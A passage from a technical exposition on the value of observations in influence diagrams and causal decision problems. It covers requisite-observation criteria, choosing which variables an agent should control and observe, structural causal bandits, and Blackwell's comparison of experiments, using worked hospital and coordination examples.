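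Working backwards can therefore miss the best strategy. Nilsson and Lauritzen's method starts by assuming that the agent acts at random at $D_1$. The message then carries no information, so every rule for $D_2$ earns 0.5. If the agent picks "always choose 0" for $D_2$, its choice at $D_1$ makes no difference, and it earns 0.5 when it could have earned 1.

The pig breeder who keeps no records has the same difficulty. The chance that a pig is sick after a positive third test depends on how the breeder treated it in the first two months, so the best rule for the third month depends on the rules for the first two.

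Deleting nonrequisite links one at a time is still safe in such graphs, but it can now leave links that have no value in any model, even when the observed variable is a chance node. This happens for two reasons, and Lee and Bareinboim's criterion deals with both.

### Working out what one did

There is always an optimal policy that is deterministic. With the other rules fixed, the expected utility after each observation is a weighted average over the actions that a rule might pick, so the agent can put all the weight on a best action without lowering expected utility. Repeating this for each decision in turn makes any optimal policy deterministic and keeps it optimal.

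The condition for this is that the agent must never face the same decision twice without knowing it. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) state it in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, which studies how much recall can be worth in the worst case. Influence diagrams meet the condition because each decision node has its own rule and comes up only once.

Under a deterministic policy, a set $S$ of variables implies every decision whose observations are all in $S$. These decisions can imply others in turn, so we add them to the set and repeat until no more can be added. Lee and Bareinboim write the result as $\lceil S\rceil$. A decision with no observations belongs to $\lceil S\rceil$ for every $S$.

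This gives a stronger test for a single observation. We still condition on the decision and its other observations, but now also on everything they imply.

Suppose a doctor reads a test result and chooses a morning dose of a drug. By evening she has forgotten the dose. She sees the test result again, along with a rough count of the pills left in the bottle, and chooses an evening dose. The patient's health depends on the illness and on both doses.

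The ordinary test does not rule out the pill count, because the path Count ← Morning dose → Health is active when the doctor knows only the result. But a doctor who follows a fixed rule can work out from the result which morning dose she must have prescribed. Conditioning on that dose as well blocks the path, so the count adds nothing.

The count could help if she had picked the morning dose at random, but she never needs to do that. It could also help a colleague who didn't know her rule.

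### A signal that two decisions share

The other kind of worthless link gives two decisions something to coordinate on. A team whose members can't talk has the same kind of graph as a forgetful agent, so we can use a team as an example.

Two cousins without phones each choose between the cinema and the park. Each is equally likely to prefer either place that day, independently of the other cousin, and knows only their own preference. Together they earn 1 point if they meet, plus 1 point for each cousin who goes to their preferred place. Both hear the result of the same coin toss on the radio. They can agree on a policy in advance.

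| Policy | Expected points after heads | Expected points after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema on heads, park on tails | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always the cinema | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cinema on heads, own preference on tails | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Always own preference | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The cousins can use the toss to meet every time without talking, but they can also do this by agreeing always to go to the cinema. The third policy uses the toss and does better after tails than after heads, so the cousins can improve on it by always acting as if the toss came up tails, which gives the fourth policy.

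The same argument works for any policy $\pi$ and any payoff that depends only on the two choices and the two preferences. Let $S$ be the shared signal, and let $s^*$ be the value of $S$ after which $\pi$ does best. Then

$$\mathrm{EU}(\pi)=\sum_s P(s)\,\mathrm{EU}(\pi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathrm{EU}(\pi\mid s^*).$$

The cousins can achieve the right-hand side without hearing the radio if each follows the rule $\pi'(d_i\mid c_i)=\pi(d_i\mid c_i,s^*)$, where $c_i$ is their own preference. This works because the signal is independent of the preferences and affects the payoff only through the cousins' choices. Lee and Bareinboim derive the result for this graph.

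The ordinary graph test keeps both links from the toss. The toss helps predict where the other cousin will go, and that choice affects the payoff, so the path through it is active.

Sometimes the best value to pretend to have observed depends on another observation. Suppose both cousins see the weather, which affects how pleasant the park is, and a newspaper headline, whose probabilities depend on the weather. For each kind of weather, they can find the headline after which their policy does best, then ignore the real headline and act as if they had seen that one. But if one cousin saw only the newspaper, the headline could be evidence about the weather, and that cousin could not work out which headline to pretend to have seen.

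### Checking several deletions together

Lee and Bareinboim's general criterion combines these two ideas. They call observations redundant under optimality if deleting them leaves the best attainable expected utility unchanged in every model, and they also use this notion to compare scopes. Given a proposed set of deletions, the criterion first checks that the variables involved can influence the payoff only through the agent's decisions. It then checks that the agent can replace each deleted observation with a value worked out from what it still sees.

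To state this exactly, let $T$ be the decisions that will lose observations and $K$ the chance observations that they will keep. Let $Z$ be a set of other variables that includes every observation to be deleted, and let $N$ be a set of unobserved background variables, which may be empty. The graph has one utility node $U$, and the analyst has already removed all nonrequisite links. Lemma 1 of the paper requires an order of the variables in $T$, $K$ and $Z$ that meets these conditions:

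1. $U\perp\Pi_T\mid\lceil T\cup K\rceil$, where $\Pi_T$ stands for the rules used at the decisions in $T$.
2. For every $C$ in $K$, the earlier variables in $Z$, the rules for the earlier decisions in $T$, and $N$ are all d-separated from $C$ by $\lceil E_C\rceil$, where $E_C$ contains the members of $T$ and $K$ that come before $C$.
3. The variables before each decision in $T$ include all its observations and none of its descendants.

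The first condition requires that, once we know the decisions and the kept observations, the rules behind the decisions don't further help predict the payoff. The second requires the same for predicting each kept observation, and covers the variables in $Z$ and $N$ as well as the rules. The third ensures that the agent could observe and act in the given order.

Under these conditions the expected utility of an optimal deterministic policy splits into two parts:

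$$\mathrm{EU}(\pi)=\sum_{u,k,t}u\,P_t(u,k)\sum_{z,n}P(n)\prod_{i}P(z_i\mid \mathrm{earlier}_i,n)\prod_{D\in T}\pi(d\mid \mathrm{pa}(D)).$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution when someone sets the decisions in $T$ to $t$, and $\mathrm{earlier}_i$ is the set of variables before $Z_i$ in the order. The first part, $u\,P_t(u,k)$, doesn't contain $z$ or $n$, so those variables matter only through the policy.

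Theorem 2 then checks whether the agent can replace the missing values. For each variable in $Z$, find the smallest set of earlier variables and background variables on which its distribution depends. Then, for each decision in $T$, start with the observations it will keep and let the set grow:

- add any decision whose observations are all in the set;
- add any variable in $Z$ if everything its distribution depends on, apart from $N$, is in the set.

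If, for every decision in $T$, the final set contains all of that decision's original observations, the deletions do not lower the best achievable expected utility. The proof goes through $N$ and then $Z$ in order and fixes each variable at its best value, given whatever it depends on. No step lowers the expected utility, because a maximum is never below an average. The growing set shows that the agent still has enough information at each decision to work out the values it needs.

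In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, the criterion deletes two observations, a toss and a rumour, although both look useful. In terms of the cousins, the first cousin hears the radio toss and then chooses a place. The second cousin knows their own preference and hears a rumour about the first cousin's choice. The rumour's reliability may depend on the toss. The payoff depends on both choices and on the second cousin's preference. The rumour looks useful because it could reveal where the first cousin went, and the toss looks useful because it affects the first cousin's choice and helps to interpret the rumour.

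To see why, take the order Toss, Preference, First choice, Rumour, Second choice. Let $K$ contain only Preference, let $Z$ contain Toss and Rumour, and let $N$ be empty. All the conditions of Lemma 1 hold. The first cousin keeps no observations, so the growing set starts empty. Toss joins it because it depends on nothing earlier, which is enough for this cousin. First choice joins next because its only observation was Toss.

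For the second cousin, the set starts with Preference. We add Toss and First choice as before, and can then add Rumour because the set already contains everything Rumour depends on. In practice, the cousins can agree in advance where the first one will go, so the first doesn't need the toss and the second doesn't need the rumour.

To apply the criterion, the analyst has to find suitable sets and a suitable order. The criterion is sound, so any deletion that passes it is safe, but determining whether it is complete is much harder.

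### When every observation can matter

Carey and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by looking for graphs in which no observation can be ruled out. Their main theorem covers graphs with one utility node $U$ that meet these conditions:

- A. Every decision can affect the payoff.
- B. Every observation is requisite for the decision that uses it.
- C. For every decision $D$ and every observation $O$ of $D$,

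$$\Pi_D\not\perp U\mid\lceil R_O\rceil,$$

where $R_O$ contains all the decisions and everything observed at any decision other than $O$, but leaves out $O$ itself.

Condition C is easier to understand if we imagine an onlooker who, apart from $O$, knows everything the agent sees and does at every decision. If $O$ is a decision, the onlooker also doesn't know what the agent saw when making it, unless the agent saw the same thing at another decision. The condition requires a path from $O$ to the payoff that is still active given everything the onlooker knows or can work out.

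If a graph meets all three conditions, every observation at every decision has positive value in at least one model. Unlike the theorem for soluble graphs, this one also covers remembered decisions.

The coin game meets the conditions. When $O$ is the remembered decision $D_1$, the onlooker knows only $D_2$, and the path $D_1\leftarrow X\to U$ is active. The doctor's pill count fails condition C because the onlooker knows the morning dose. The cousins' radio toss fails condition C because the only path from the toss to the payoff goes through the cousins' choices, which the onlooker knows.

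Since an agent can plan its own actions in advance, remembering one helps only if the action gives information about something the agent could not plan for, such as a coin flip. A path that makes a decision worth remembering must therefore start by going backwards from that decision to a chance node that the agent saw when making it. Condition C provably guarantees such a path.

The condition must hold for every observation in the graph, even if we care about only one. As in the box game for agents that remember enough, the other observations in the model give the agent a reason to pass its message on, so each of them needs its own path to the payoff.

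The theorem shows that Lee and Bareinboim's first condition is needed. Condition C holds when that first condition fails for every observation, and in such a graph any criterion that ruled out an observation would be unsound.

### More bits than the other routes can carry

The models that worked for one decision can fail in an insoluble graph, because the agent may decode a message at an earlier decision and pass on the answer. Let $X$ and $Q$ be fair bits, and let $W=X\oplus Q$. At $D_1$ the agent sees $X$ and $W$. At $D_2$ it sees $X$ and its earlier action, and it earns 1 if $D_2=Q$. The intended solution is to pass on $W$ at $D_1$ and combine it with $X$ at $D_2$. But the agent can instead compute $Q=X\oplus W$ at $D_1$ and pass that on. Seeing $X$ again at $D_2$ is then worth nothing, because the agent can just repeat its earlier action.

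Carey and colleagues fix this by giving the agent more information to communicate than its first action can carry. In their model for the same graph, $Q$ is a pair of hidden bits, which we can picture as the contents of two boxes. The coin $X$ selects one of the boxes. At $D_1$ the agent sees the coin and the bit in that box, and leaves itself a one-bit note. At $D_2$ it sees the coin and the note, then names a box and states which bit is in it. It earns 1 if the statement is true.

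An agent that sees the coin both times writes down the bit, later names the coin's box, and always earns 1. Now suppose it can't see the coin at $D_2$. The note has only two possible values, so the agent has at most two statements to choose from. There are four equally likely situations at $D_1$, one for each combination of box and bit. Each statement is certain to be true in only one of them, so at least two situations remain in which the agent can do no better than guess. Its best expected payoff is

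$$\tfrac14(1+1+0.5+0.5)=0.75,$$

and seeing the coin at $D_2$ is worth 0.25.

The general proof replaces the coin with a string of $k$ random bits, which serves as a box number, and the two boxes with a string of $2^k$ bits. With more colliders on the info path, the strings get longer quickly, because each string after the first has one bit for every possible value of the string before it. Each collider shows the bit at the position given by the previous string. The agent can be sure of the full payoff only if it passes on the original box number and the bits the colliders showed it.

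Let $b$ be the largest number of observations that any decision has, and let $c$ be the largest number of the proof's paths that run through one node. When the next node on the control path is a chance node, the agent's observations at the decision, other than the one under test, carry at most $bc$ bits in total. If $k>bc$, the agent cannot produce all $2^k$ box numbers from at most $2^{bc}$ cases, so it sometimes passes along a wrong one.

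If the next node is another decision, the agent may see the whole string of $2^k$ bits and have to pass on the right one. Without the box number, it doesn't know which bit that is, so to be safe it would have to communicate the whole string. But its action has far too few possible values to distinguish all $2^{2^k}$ strings, so two different strings must lead to the same action whatever else the agent sees. The agent makes a mistake when the payoff depends on a bit where those two strings differ.

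This second case needs $2^k>(k+c)bc$. The paper chooses the smallest $k$ that satisfies this inequality, but the first case needs $k>bc$, and that choice doesn't always satisfy it. A large enough $k$ satisfies both, so the theorem is unaffected.

### Hiding a coin from the other decisions

In many insoluble graphs, condition C fails and Lee and Bareinboim's criterion doesn't delete the observation, so neither result applies. Carey and colleagues prove that if the conditions of Lemma 1 cannot be met for an observation, the graph still contains an info path and a control path that lead to the payoff or to another observation. They could not always turn these paths into a model in which the observation has value.

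They succeeded with one of their graphs. At $D_1$ the agent sees a coin and the contents of both boxes. At $D_2$ it sees its earlier action, a copy of the coin and the coin itself, and it names a box and states what is in it. The question is whether seeing the coin itself at $D_2$ can have value. The theorem doesn't apply, because the coin is connected to the payoff only through things the agent sees or does at one decision or the other.

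In the type of model the theorem covers, $D_1$ passes on both the coin and the bit in the coin's box, so at $D_2$ the agent can read the coin from its own message. The new model instead hides the coin. It limits $D_1$ to a single bit and makes the copy wrong 1% of the time. The agent earns 10 points for correctly stating the contents of the named box and 1 more if that box's number matches the copy.

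| At $D_2$ the agent | Expected points for contents | Expected points for number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees the coin and names the coin's box | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| doesn't see the coin and names the copy's box | 9.95 | 1 | 10.95 |
| doesn't see the coin and always names box 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

In the first two rows the agent uses $D_1$ to record the bit in the coin's box, and in the third it records the bit in box 0. The second row has 9.95 because the copy is wrong in 1% of cases, and the agent then names the other box and is right about its contents half the time. Without seeing the coin at $D_2$, the agent can't do better than 10.95, so seeing it there is worth 0.04.

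Hiding the coin at $D_2$ stops working when the graph has two more decisions. The agent sees the coin at both of them, and it sees both actions at $D_2$. The two decisions are supposed to relay the copy to the payoff, but the agent can instead choose its two actions so that their exclusive-or equals the coin. At $D_2$ it combines them to recover the coin and names the right box. It can also make the relayed value equal the coin, which removes the 1% error. The agent then earns the maximum of 11 without seeing the coin at $D_2$.

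Carey and colleagues describe this as superimposing the coin on the other decisions. The observation is worthless in this model, but another model on the same graph might give it value. Proving the criterion complete would require a way to hide information that works even when other decisions can pass it on. A counterexample would be a graph where the agent can recover the information in every model, but the criterion does not delete the link.

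In 2024 Carey and colleagues left the question open.

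## Choosing where to intervene and what to observe

In the problems so far, the graph fixed which variables the agent decides, but in practice someone often has to choose this too. A hospital could let a computer program choose each patient's drug, let it choose only the form on which a nurse orders the drug, or leave both choices to the staff. Lee and Bareinboim show that an agent that controls and observes everything possible can do worse than one that controls less, however much it learns.

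When an agent controls a variable, it replaces the variable's natural mechanism, which is whatever sets the value when the agent leaves it alone. That mechanism can respond to causes the agent cannot see. Taking control cuts the arrows from those causes, so the variable no longer responds to them.

### Taking over from a nurse

Lee and Bareinboim's opening example uses abstract binary variables, but its equations can describe a hospital. Half the patients are on a ward for serious cases ($C=0$) and half on a ward for mild ones ($C=1$). One of two drugs is right for each patient, and only the examining nurse can tell which one ($H_2$). The nurse orders a drug, $X_2$, on a form with layout $X_1$. Each ward has its own layout, and a nurse who gets the other ward's form ticks the wrong box. A clerk sends the right form 80% of the time. Serious cases recover only with the right drug, while mild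 cases recover with either.

In symbols, let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be fair coins that the program cannot see, and let $\varepsilon$ be the clerk's error, which is 1 with probability 0.2. Then

$$C=H_1,\qquad X_1=H_1\oplus\varepsilon,\qquad X_2=H_2\oplus X_1\oplus C,$$

and the payoff $U$ is 1 if $X_2=H_2$ or $C=1$, and 0 otherwise. The third equation means that the nurse orders the right drug exactly when the form fits the ward.

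If the program does not intervene, the form fits whenever the clerk makes no error. All the mild cases and 80% of the serious ones recover, so the expected payoff is $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.8=0.9$.

If the program controls only the form and observes the ward, it can set $X_1=C$. The nurse then always orders the right drug, and the expected payoff is 1.0.

If the program controls both the form and the drug, it has to choose the drug without knowing $H_2$. The ward and the form are independent of $H_2$, so the program picks the right drug half the time. The expected payoff is $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.5=0.75$, lower than if the program had done nothing. More data would not help, because 0.75 is the best a program with these controls can do even if it knows every probability.

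This is consistent with the rule that free information cannot lower expected utility. The program that takes over the choice of drug observes as much as before, but the nurse's examination no longer affects which drug the patient gets. The program cannot imitate the nurse because it does not observe $H_2$.

Lee and Bareinboim describe the best policy as controlling $X_1$ given $C$, though in this model the program does not need to see $C$. It can send the serious ward's form to everyone. The nurses on the mild ward will then order the wrong drug, but their patients recover anyway. Seeing the ward would be valuable if every patient needed the right drug.

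| Program controls | Program observes | Payoff if only serious cases need the right drug | Payoff if everyone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Form | Nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Form | Ward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drug | Ward | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Form and drug | Ward and form | 0.75 | 0.5 |

An agent can take control without losing the information if it sees what the natural mechanism would have done. A program that saw the nurse's tick, the form and the ward could work out the right drug, because $H_2=X_2\oplus X_1\oplus C$.

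*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates this with a crooked casino. Which of two slot machines a gambler is inclined to play depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino adjusts the odds to exploit this, so gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. Inspectors who assign gamblers to machines at random measure a win rate of 30% on both, which is the legal minimum. But a gambler who notices the inclination and plays the other machine wins 45% of the time, according to the casino's payout table. Observing the inclination is therefore worth 0.15 wins per game compared with choosing a machine at random.

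### Scopes and how they compare

A scope lists the variables the agent controls and, for each one, what the agent observes before setting it. To draw the graph for a scope, we delete every arrow into each controlled variable and add information links from its observations. The resulting graph must be acyclic. In the empty scope, the agent controls nothing and the graph is unchanged.

The hospital example has 15 scopes. The program can leave the form alone, control it without observing anything, or control it after observing the ward. For each of these three options, it can leave the drug alone or control it after observing any of the four subsets of ward and form.

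One scope is at least as good as another if its best attainable expected utility is at least as high in every model with the graph. This gives only a partial order, because some pairs of scopes rank differently in different models. In the original hospital, controlling the form given the ward yields 1.0, while controlling the drug given the ward yields 0.75. If the nurses instead order drugs at random and the right drug depends only on the ward, controlling the drug yields 1.0 and controlling the form yields only 0.75, because half the serious cases get the wrong drug.

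Lee and Bareinboim use this order to define which scopes are worth considering. A scope is non-redundant if, for some model and some policy, dropping any of its controlled variables or observations changes the expected payoff. Dropping a controlled variable means returning it to its natural mechanism. They prove that a scope is non-redundant if and only if, according to the graph, every controlled variable can affect the payoff and every observation is requisite.

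Controlling both the form and the drug fails this test. Once the program observes the ward, the form adds no information about which drug to choose, so the link from form to drug is nonrequisite. Without that link, the form cannot affect the patient.

Among scopes that meet the stricter standard of non-redundancy under optimality, described in the section on agents that forget, a scope is possibly optimal if it does strictly better than all the others in at least one model. In the hospital example, the only possibly optimal scopes are controlling the form given the ward and controlling the drug given the ward. An agent that knows the graph but none of the probabilities can ignore the other 13 scopes.

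### Improving a scope

Lee and Bareinboim rule out scopes by finding changes that never make a scope worse. The simplest is to let the agent observe one more variable before setting a variable it already controls, provided the controlled variable does not affect the observed one. This does no harm because the agent can always ignore the observation.

Adding a controlled variable is riskier, as the nurse's case shows, but it is safe when the agent can imitate the natural mechanism well enough. For example, a program that takes over the form and sees the ward can copy the clerk by sending the right form with probability 0.8. This yields 0.9, the same as leaving the form alone, so the best policy for the form yields at least 0.9.

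In general, suppose the agent wants to control $X$ after observing a set $Z$. The operation is safe if $X$ does not affect anything in $Z$ and if, in the graph without the arrows out of $X$,

$$U\perp X\mid\lceil Z\rceil.$$

As before, $\lceil Z\rceil$ is $Z$ together with the decisions it implies. The d-separation means that no hidden cause connects $X$ to the payoff once the agent knows $Z$. Under these conditions,

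$$\sum_{u,x,z}u\,P(z)\,P(x\mid z)\,P(u\mid x,z)=\sum_{u,x,z}u\,P_x(u,z)\,P(x\mid z),$$

where $P_x$ is the distribution when the agent sets $X$ to $x$. The left side is the expected payoff under the natural mechanism. The right side is the expected payoff of an agent that sees $z$ and draws $x$ with the natural probability $P(x\mid z)$. The drug does not meet the condition, because the path $X_2\leftarrow H_2\to U$ stays active whatever the program knows about the ward.

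This rule can be too strict when an agent wants to control several variables at once. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's graphs, the observation that would block a hidden cause of $X_2$ is itself an effect of $X_1$, so the rule does not allow controlling both. They instead compare the real agent with an imaginary one that sees everything the natural mechanisms respond to, including hidden causes. The imaginary agent can reproduce those mechanisms exactly, so it does at least as well as the original scope. If their criterion for redundancy under optimality shows that the imaginary agent can do equally well without seeing the hidden causes, the real agent also does at least as well as the original scope.

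Taking control of a variable can also make new observations available. Suppose a clinic requests a patient's old records only after a treatment has failed. In the natural graph, the request and the records come after the outcome, so the doctor can't use the records to choose the treatment. If the doctor controls the request and makes it at the start, the records arrive in time. An analyst who deleted everything downstream of the payoff would miss this scope.

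Only the test for non-redundancy is exact. Lee and Bareinboim prove that their conditions for redundancy under optimality, and for one scope being at least as good as another, are sufficient, but they do not prove that the conditions are necessary. An analyst who uses them to discard scopes will keep every scope that could be optimal, but may also keep some that never are. In 2026 Bareinboim and colleagues still called a complete characterisation an open problem.

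### Structural causal bandits

*Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) gives a complete solution for the case without observations. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average payoffs it has to learn. In a structural causal bandit, each arm either fixes some variables at particular values or leaves them all alone. The agent knows the causal graph but not the probabilities. Its regret is the total payoff it loses, on average, by not choosing the best arm from the start.

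The first step is to remove sets with superfluous members, which leaves the minimal intervention sets, where every variable can affect the payoff by a path that avoids the others in the set. The second step is to find which minimal sets are possibly optimal, meaning that in some model the best arm on that set beats the best arm on every other minimal set.

If no hidden cause affects both the payoff and one of its ancestors, the answer is to control all the payoff's parents. Otherwise there may be several possibly optimal sets, and the following test identifies them when the agent can control every variable except the payoff. To test a set $W$:

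1. Delete all arrows into $W$, including those from hidden causes, and keep only the payoff and its remaining ancestors.
2. Start a territory that contains only the payoff. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the territory, then everything downstream of the members, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. Find the border, which consists of the parents of the territory that lie outside it.

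$W$ is possibly optimal if and only if it is the border. Intervening on the border sets the variables around the territory and leaves those inside it to their natural mechanisms, which may respond to hidden causes of the payoff.

In the graph $X_1\to X_2\to U$, suppose a hidden variable $H$ causes both $X_2$ and $U$. If $W$ is empty, the territory grows from $U$ to include $X_2$, and its border is $\{X_1\}$, so intervening on nothing is never the only best choice. The sets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2\}$ pass the test, but $\{X_1,X_2\}$ fails.

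Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that show why neither set can be ruled out. Let $X_1$ and $H$ be fair coins and let $X_2=X_1\oplus H$. If the payoff is $X_2\oplus H$, setting $X_1=1$ always earns 1, and intervening on any other set earns at most 0.5 on average. If the payoff is $X_2+H$, setting $X_2=1$ earns 1.5 on average, while setting $X_1$ earns 1.

In simulations, Lee and Bareinboim compared a bandit algorithm that tries only possibly optimal sets with versions that try all minimal sets, all sets, or only arms that fix every variable at once. The table shows cumulative regret, with the number of arms in brackets. The first row is for kl-UCB, a standard algorithm, and the others are for Thompson sampling.

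| Simulation | Possibly optimal sets | Minimal sets | All sets | Every variable at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden causes, 1,000 rounds | 3 (4) | 48 (49) | 72 (81) | 12 (16) |
| $X_1\to X_2\to U$ with a hidden cause, 1,000 rounds | 16 (4) | 21 (5) | 43 (9) | 272 (4) |
| Larger graph with hidden causes, 10,000 rounds | 91 (16) | 472 (75) | 1,469 (243) | 2,785 (32) |

Fixing every variable works tolerably when there are no hidden causes. In the other two simulations, the best arm leaves some variables alone, so an agent that fixes everything never plays it, and its regret keeps growing. The agent that tries all sets eventually finds the best arm but wastes many rounds on arms the graph could have ruled out.

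The graph can also help the agent learn about one arm from the results of another, because the arms share mechanisms. In a later simulation that Bareinboim and colleagues report, regret after 10,000 rounds was 656 when the agent tried all sets, 359 when it tried only possibly optimal sets, and 281 when it also pooled data across arms.

### Searching over scopes

Observations give an agent many more arms to learn about. Bareinboim and colleagues ran the 0.75 against 1.0 example as a bandit problem. An agent that tried only possibly optimal scopes had an average regret of 50. An agent that also tried dominated scopes that were non-redundant under optimality had a regret of 195, and one that tried every scope had a regret of 1,135. The agent that always controlled both variables had a regret of 3,198, because it lost at least 0.25 per round however much it learned.

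Two papers from 2023 applied these ideas to problems where every trial is expensive. Arsenyan, Grosnit and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation*, search over possibly optimal scopes when the variables are continuous. Their method fits a statistical model of the payoff to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. They illustrate the need for both observation and causal structure with the model

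$$X_1=C=H_1,\qquad X_2=H_2\,e^{-(X_1+C)^2},\qquad U=H_2X_2+C,$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. An agent that sees $C$ and sets $X_1=-C$ earns 1/3 on average. Without seeing $C$, no choice of what to control earns as much as 1/4. An agent that controls both $X_1$ and $X_2$ earns 0 even if it sees $C$, because $X_2$ no longer tracks $H_2$. The method finds the scopes by brute force, which takes time exponential in the number of variables.

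Hammar and Dhir (2023), in *Optimal Observation-Intervention Trade-Off in Optimisation Problems with Causal Structure*, consider a different use of observation, which is to estimate an action's effect without taking the action. The agent collects data on the undisturbed system and calculates the effect from the causal graph. This is often cheaper than trying the action. They cite average US costs of $40 for a prostate cancer screening test and $34,720 for surgical removal of the prostate. Hidden causes can make the calculation impossible, in which case the agent has to intervene. When both options are available, they treat the choice as a stopping problem, in which the agent observes until another observation is no longer worth its cost and then intervenes.

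### Controlling a single variable

In other problems the agent can control only one variable and must choose which one. Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits*, solve this for graphs without hidden common causes. Their agent sees at least all the ancestors of the variable it controls, so it can imitate any mechanism that would naturally set that variable, and taking control never destroys information. An agent that could control all the payoff's parents should do so, but an agent limited to one variable may do better by controlling one further upstream.

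Suppose $A$ affects the payoff through two of the payoff's parents, $P_1$ and $P_2$. By controlling $A$, the agent can influence both parents at once, which it can't do by controlling either parent alone. If another variable $B$ affects the payoff only through $A$, controlling $B$ is never better than controlling $A$. Simoes and colleagues prove that the variables worth trying are exactly the payoff's parents and any variable that has paths to two different parents, where the paths share only their starting point.

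Their algorithm finds this set in time proportional to the size of the graph. It labels each parent of the payoff with its own name, then works backwards through the payoff's other ancestors. If a variable's children all have the same label, the variable takes that label and the algorithm drops it from the search. If the children have different labels, the algorithm keeps the variable and labels it with its own name.

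How much the algorithm narrows the search depends on the graph. In random graphs with 500 variables, it kept 17% of the payoff's ancestors when each variable had an average of two arrows, incoming and outgoing combined, and 77% when the average was eleven. Graphs of real systems tend to be sparse, and the algorithm removed over 90% of the search space for some of the largest ones that Simoes and colleagues tested.

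### Several payoffs

A hospital may care about both recovery and side effects without a fixed rule for trading one off against the other. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, extend the 2018 test to such problems, again without observations. They look for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well on every payoff and better on at least one.

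Their November 2026 paper gives an exact graphical test for the sets that can be Pareto-optimal in some model. It also corrects a 2025 theorem by Bhatija and colleagues, which was stated as exact but accepts some sets that are never Pareto-optimal. In one counterexample, the older test accepts intervening on nothing, even though one variable affects only the second payoff and some setting of it does at least as well on that payoff as leaving it alone.

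Randomising can help when there is more than one payoff, though it never helps with a single payoff. In one model, leaving a variable alone gives average payoffs of (0.25, 0.25), setting it to 0 gives (0, 1), and setting it to 1 gives (0.5, 0). Neither setting beats leaving it alone on both payoffs. But an agent that sets the variable to 0 a third of the time and to 1 otherwise gets (1/3, 1/3), which is better on both. In simulations of 25,000 rounds, a bandit algorithm that checked for such mixtures had a regret of 359. Without this check, the same algorithm never discarded the option of doing nothing and had a regret of 694.

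### When the graph is wrong or unknown

These methods all assume the agent has the right causal graph. The most damaging mistake is leaving out a hidden cause. Suppose the hospital's analyst doesn't realise that the nurses can tell which drug a patient needs, and draws the graph without $H_2$. Controlling the drug given the ward then appears at least as good as every other scope, so the program tries nothing else. It earns 0.75 per patient indefinitely when it could earn 1.0.

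Including a hidden cause that does not exist is a safer mistake than omitting one that does, because an arrow allows a dependence without requiring one. In the graph $X_1\to X_2\to U$ with no hidden causes, $\{X_2\}$ is the only set worth intervening on. If the analyst adds a hidden cause of $X_2$ and $U$, $\{X_1\}$ also becomes worth trying, and adding another hidden cause of $X_1$ and $U$ adds the option of not intervening at all. With two values per variable, the number of arms rises from two to four to five, so the agent learns more slowly, but the best arm is still among them.

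Experiments can expose a hidden cause that is missing from the graph. On the serious ward, 80% of patients recover when a nurse orders a given drug for them. If the program orders that drug for everyone on the ward, only 50% recover. Without $H_2$ in the graph, the two rates would have to be equal.

An agent with no graph can try every scope, but the simulations show that this increases regret. Alternatively, it can learn the graph. Lee and Bareinboim suggested in 2018 that a bandit agent could use its first rounds to do this, since every arm it plays is also an experiment. Elahi and colleagues argued in 2024 that an agent needs to discover only part of the graph to learn without lasting regret. They left for future work how to learn the graph and the best policy together in problems with several payoffs.

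## Ranking and bounding observations when payoffs are unknown

The graph test shows only whether an observation can be worth something. Someone choosing between two useful observations also wants to know which is worth more, and perhaps the most either could be worth. The answers usually depend on the payoffs, which may be unknown. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic machine can't foresee every decision its doctors will use it for. Still, some comparisons and bounds hold for all payoffs.

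### Garbled copies

Suppose the doctor can have either the machine's result or the typed report, in which the typist gets 5% of results wrong. The report is a garbled copy, or garbling, of the result. Whatever the treatments and payoffs are, the doctor can do at least as well with the result, because she can flip it herself 5% of the time and then do whatever she would have done with the report.

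Let $Q$ be a matrix that gives the probability of each result of one source in each state of the world, with a row for each state and a column for each result. Let $P$ be the same kind of matrix for a second source. Then $P$ is a garbling of $Q$ if $QM=P$ for some matrix $M$ with nonnegative entries and rows that sum to 1. Each entry of $M$ is the probability of replacing a given result of the first source with a given result of the second. These probabilities must be the same in every state, because the person replacing the results doesn't know the state.

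The doctor's weak test is a garbled copy of the good one in this sense, even though nobody made it by garbling. With rows for sick and healthy patients and columns for positive and negative results,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.614&0.386\\0.471&0.529\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A doctor with the good test could imitate the weak one by writing "positive" after 61% of positive results and 47% of negative ones, so the weak test can't be more valuable than the good one for any decision about this disease.

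Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, so one source is at least as good as another for every expected-utility maximiser, whatever the actions, payoffs and prior probabilities, exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for two states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein proved it for sources with finitely many results before Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved it in general.

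### Two tests that no one can rank

A third test, the specific test, has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. The table compares the three tests when 30% of patients are sick. In the last column, the drug is harsher and treatment yields 40 instead of 80, so a doctor without a test would treat nobody.

| Test | Chance of disease after positive | Chance of disease after negative | Value if treatment yields 80 | Value if treatment yields 40 |
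|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 65.9% | 5.1% | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Specific | 83.7% | 15.3% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
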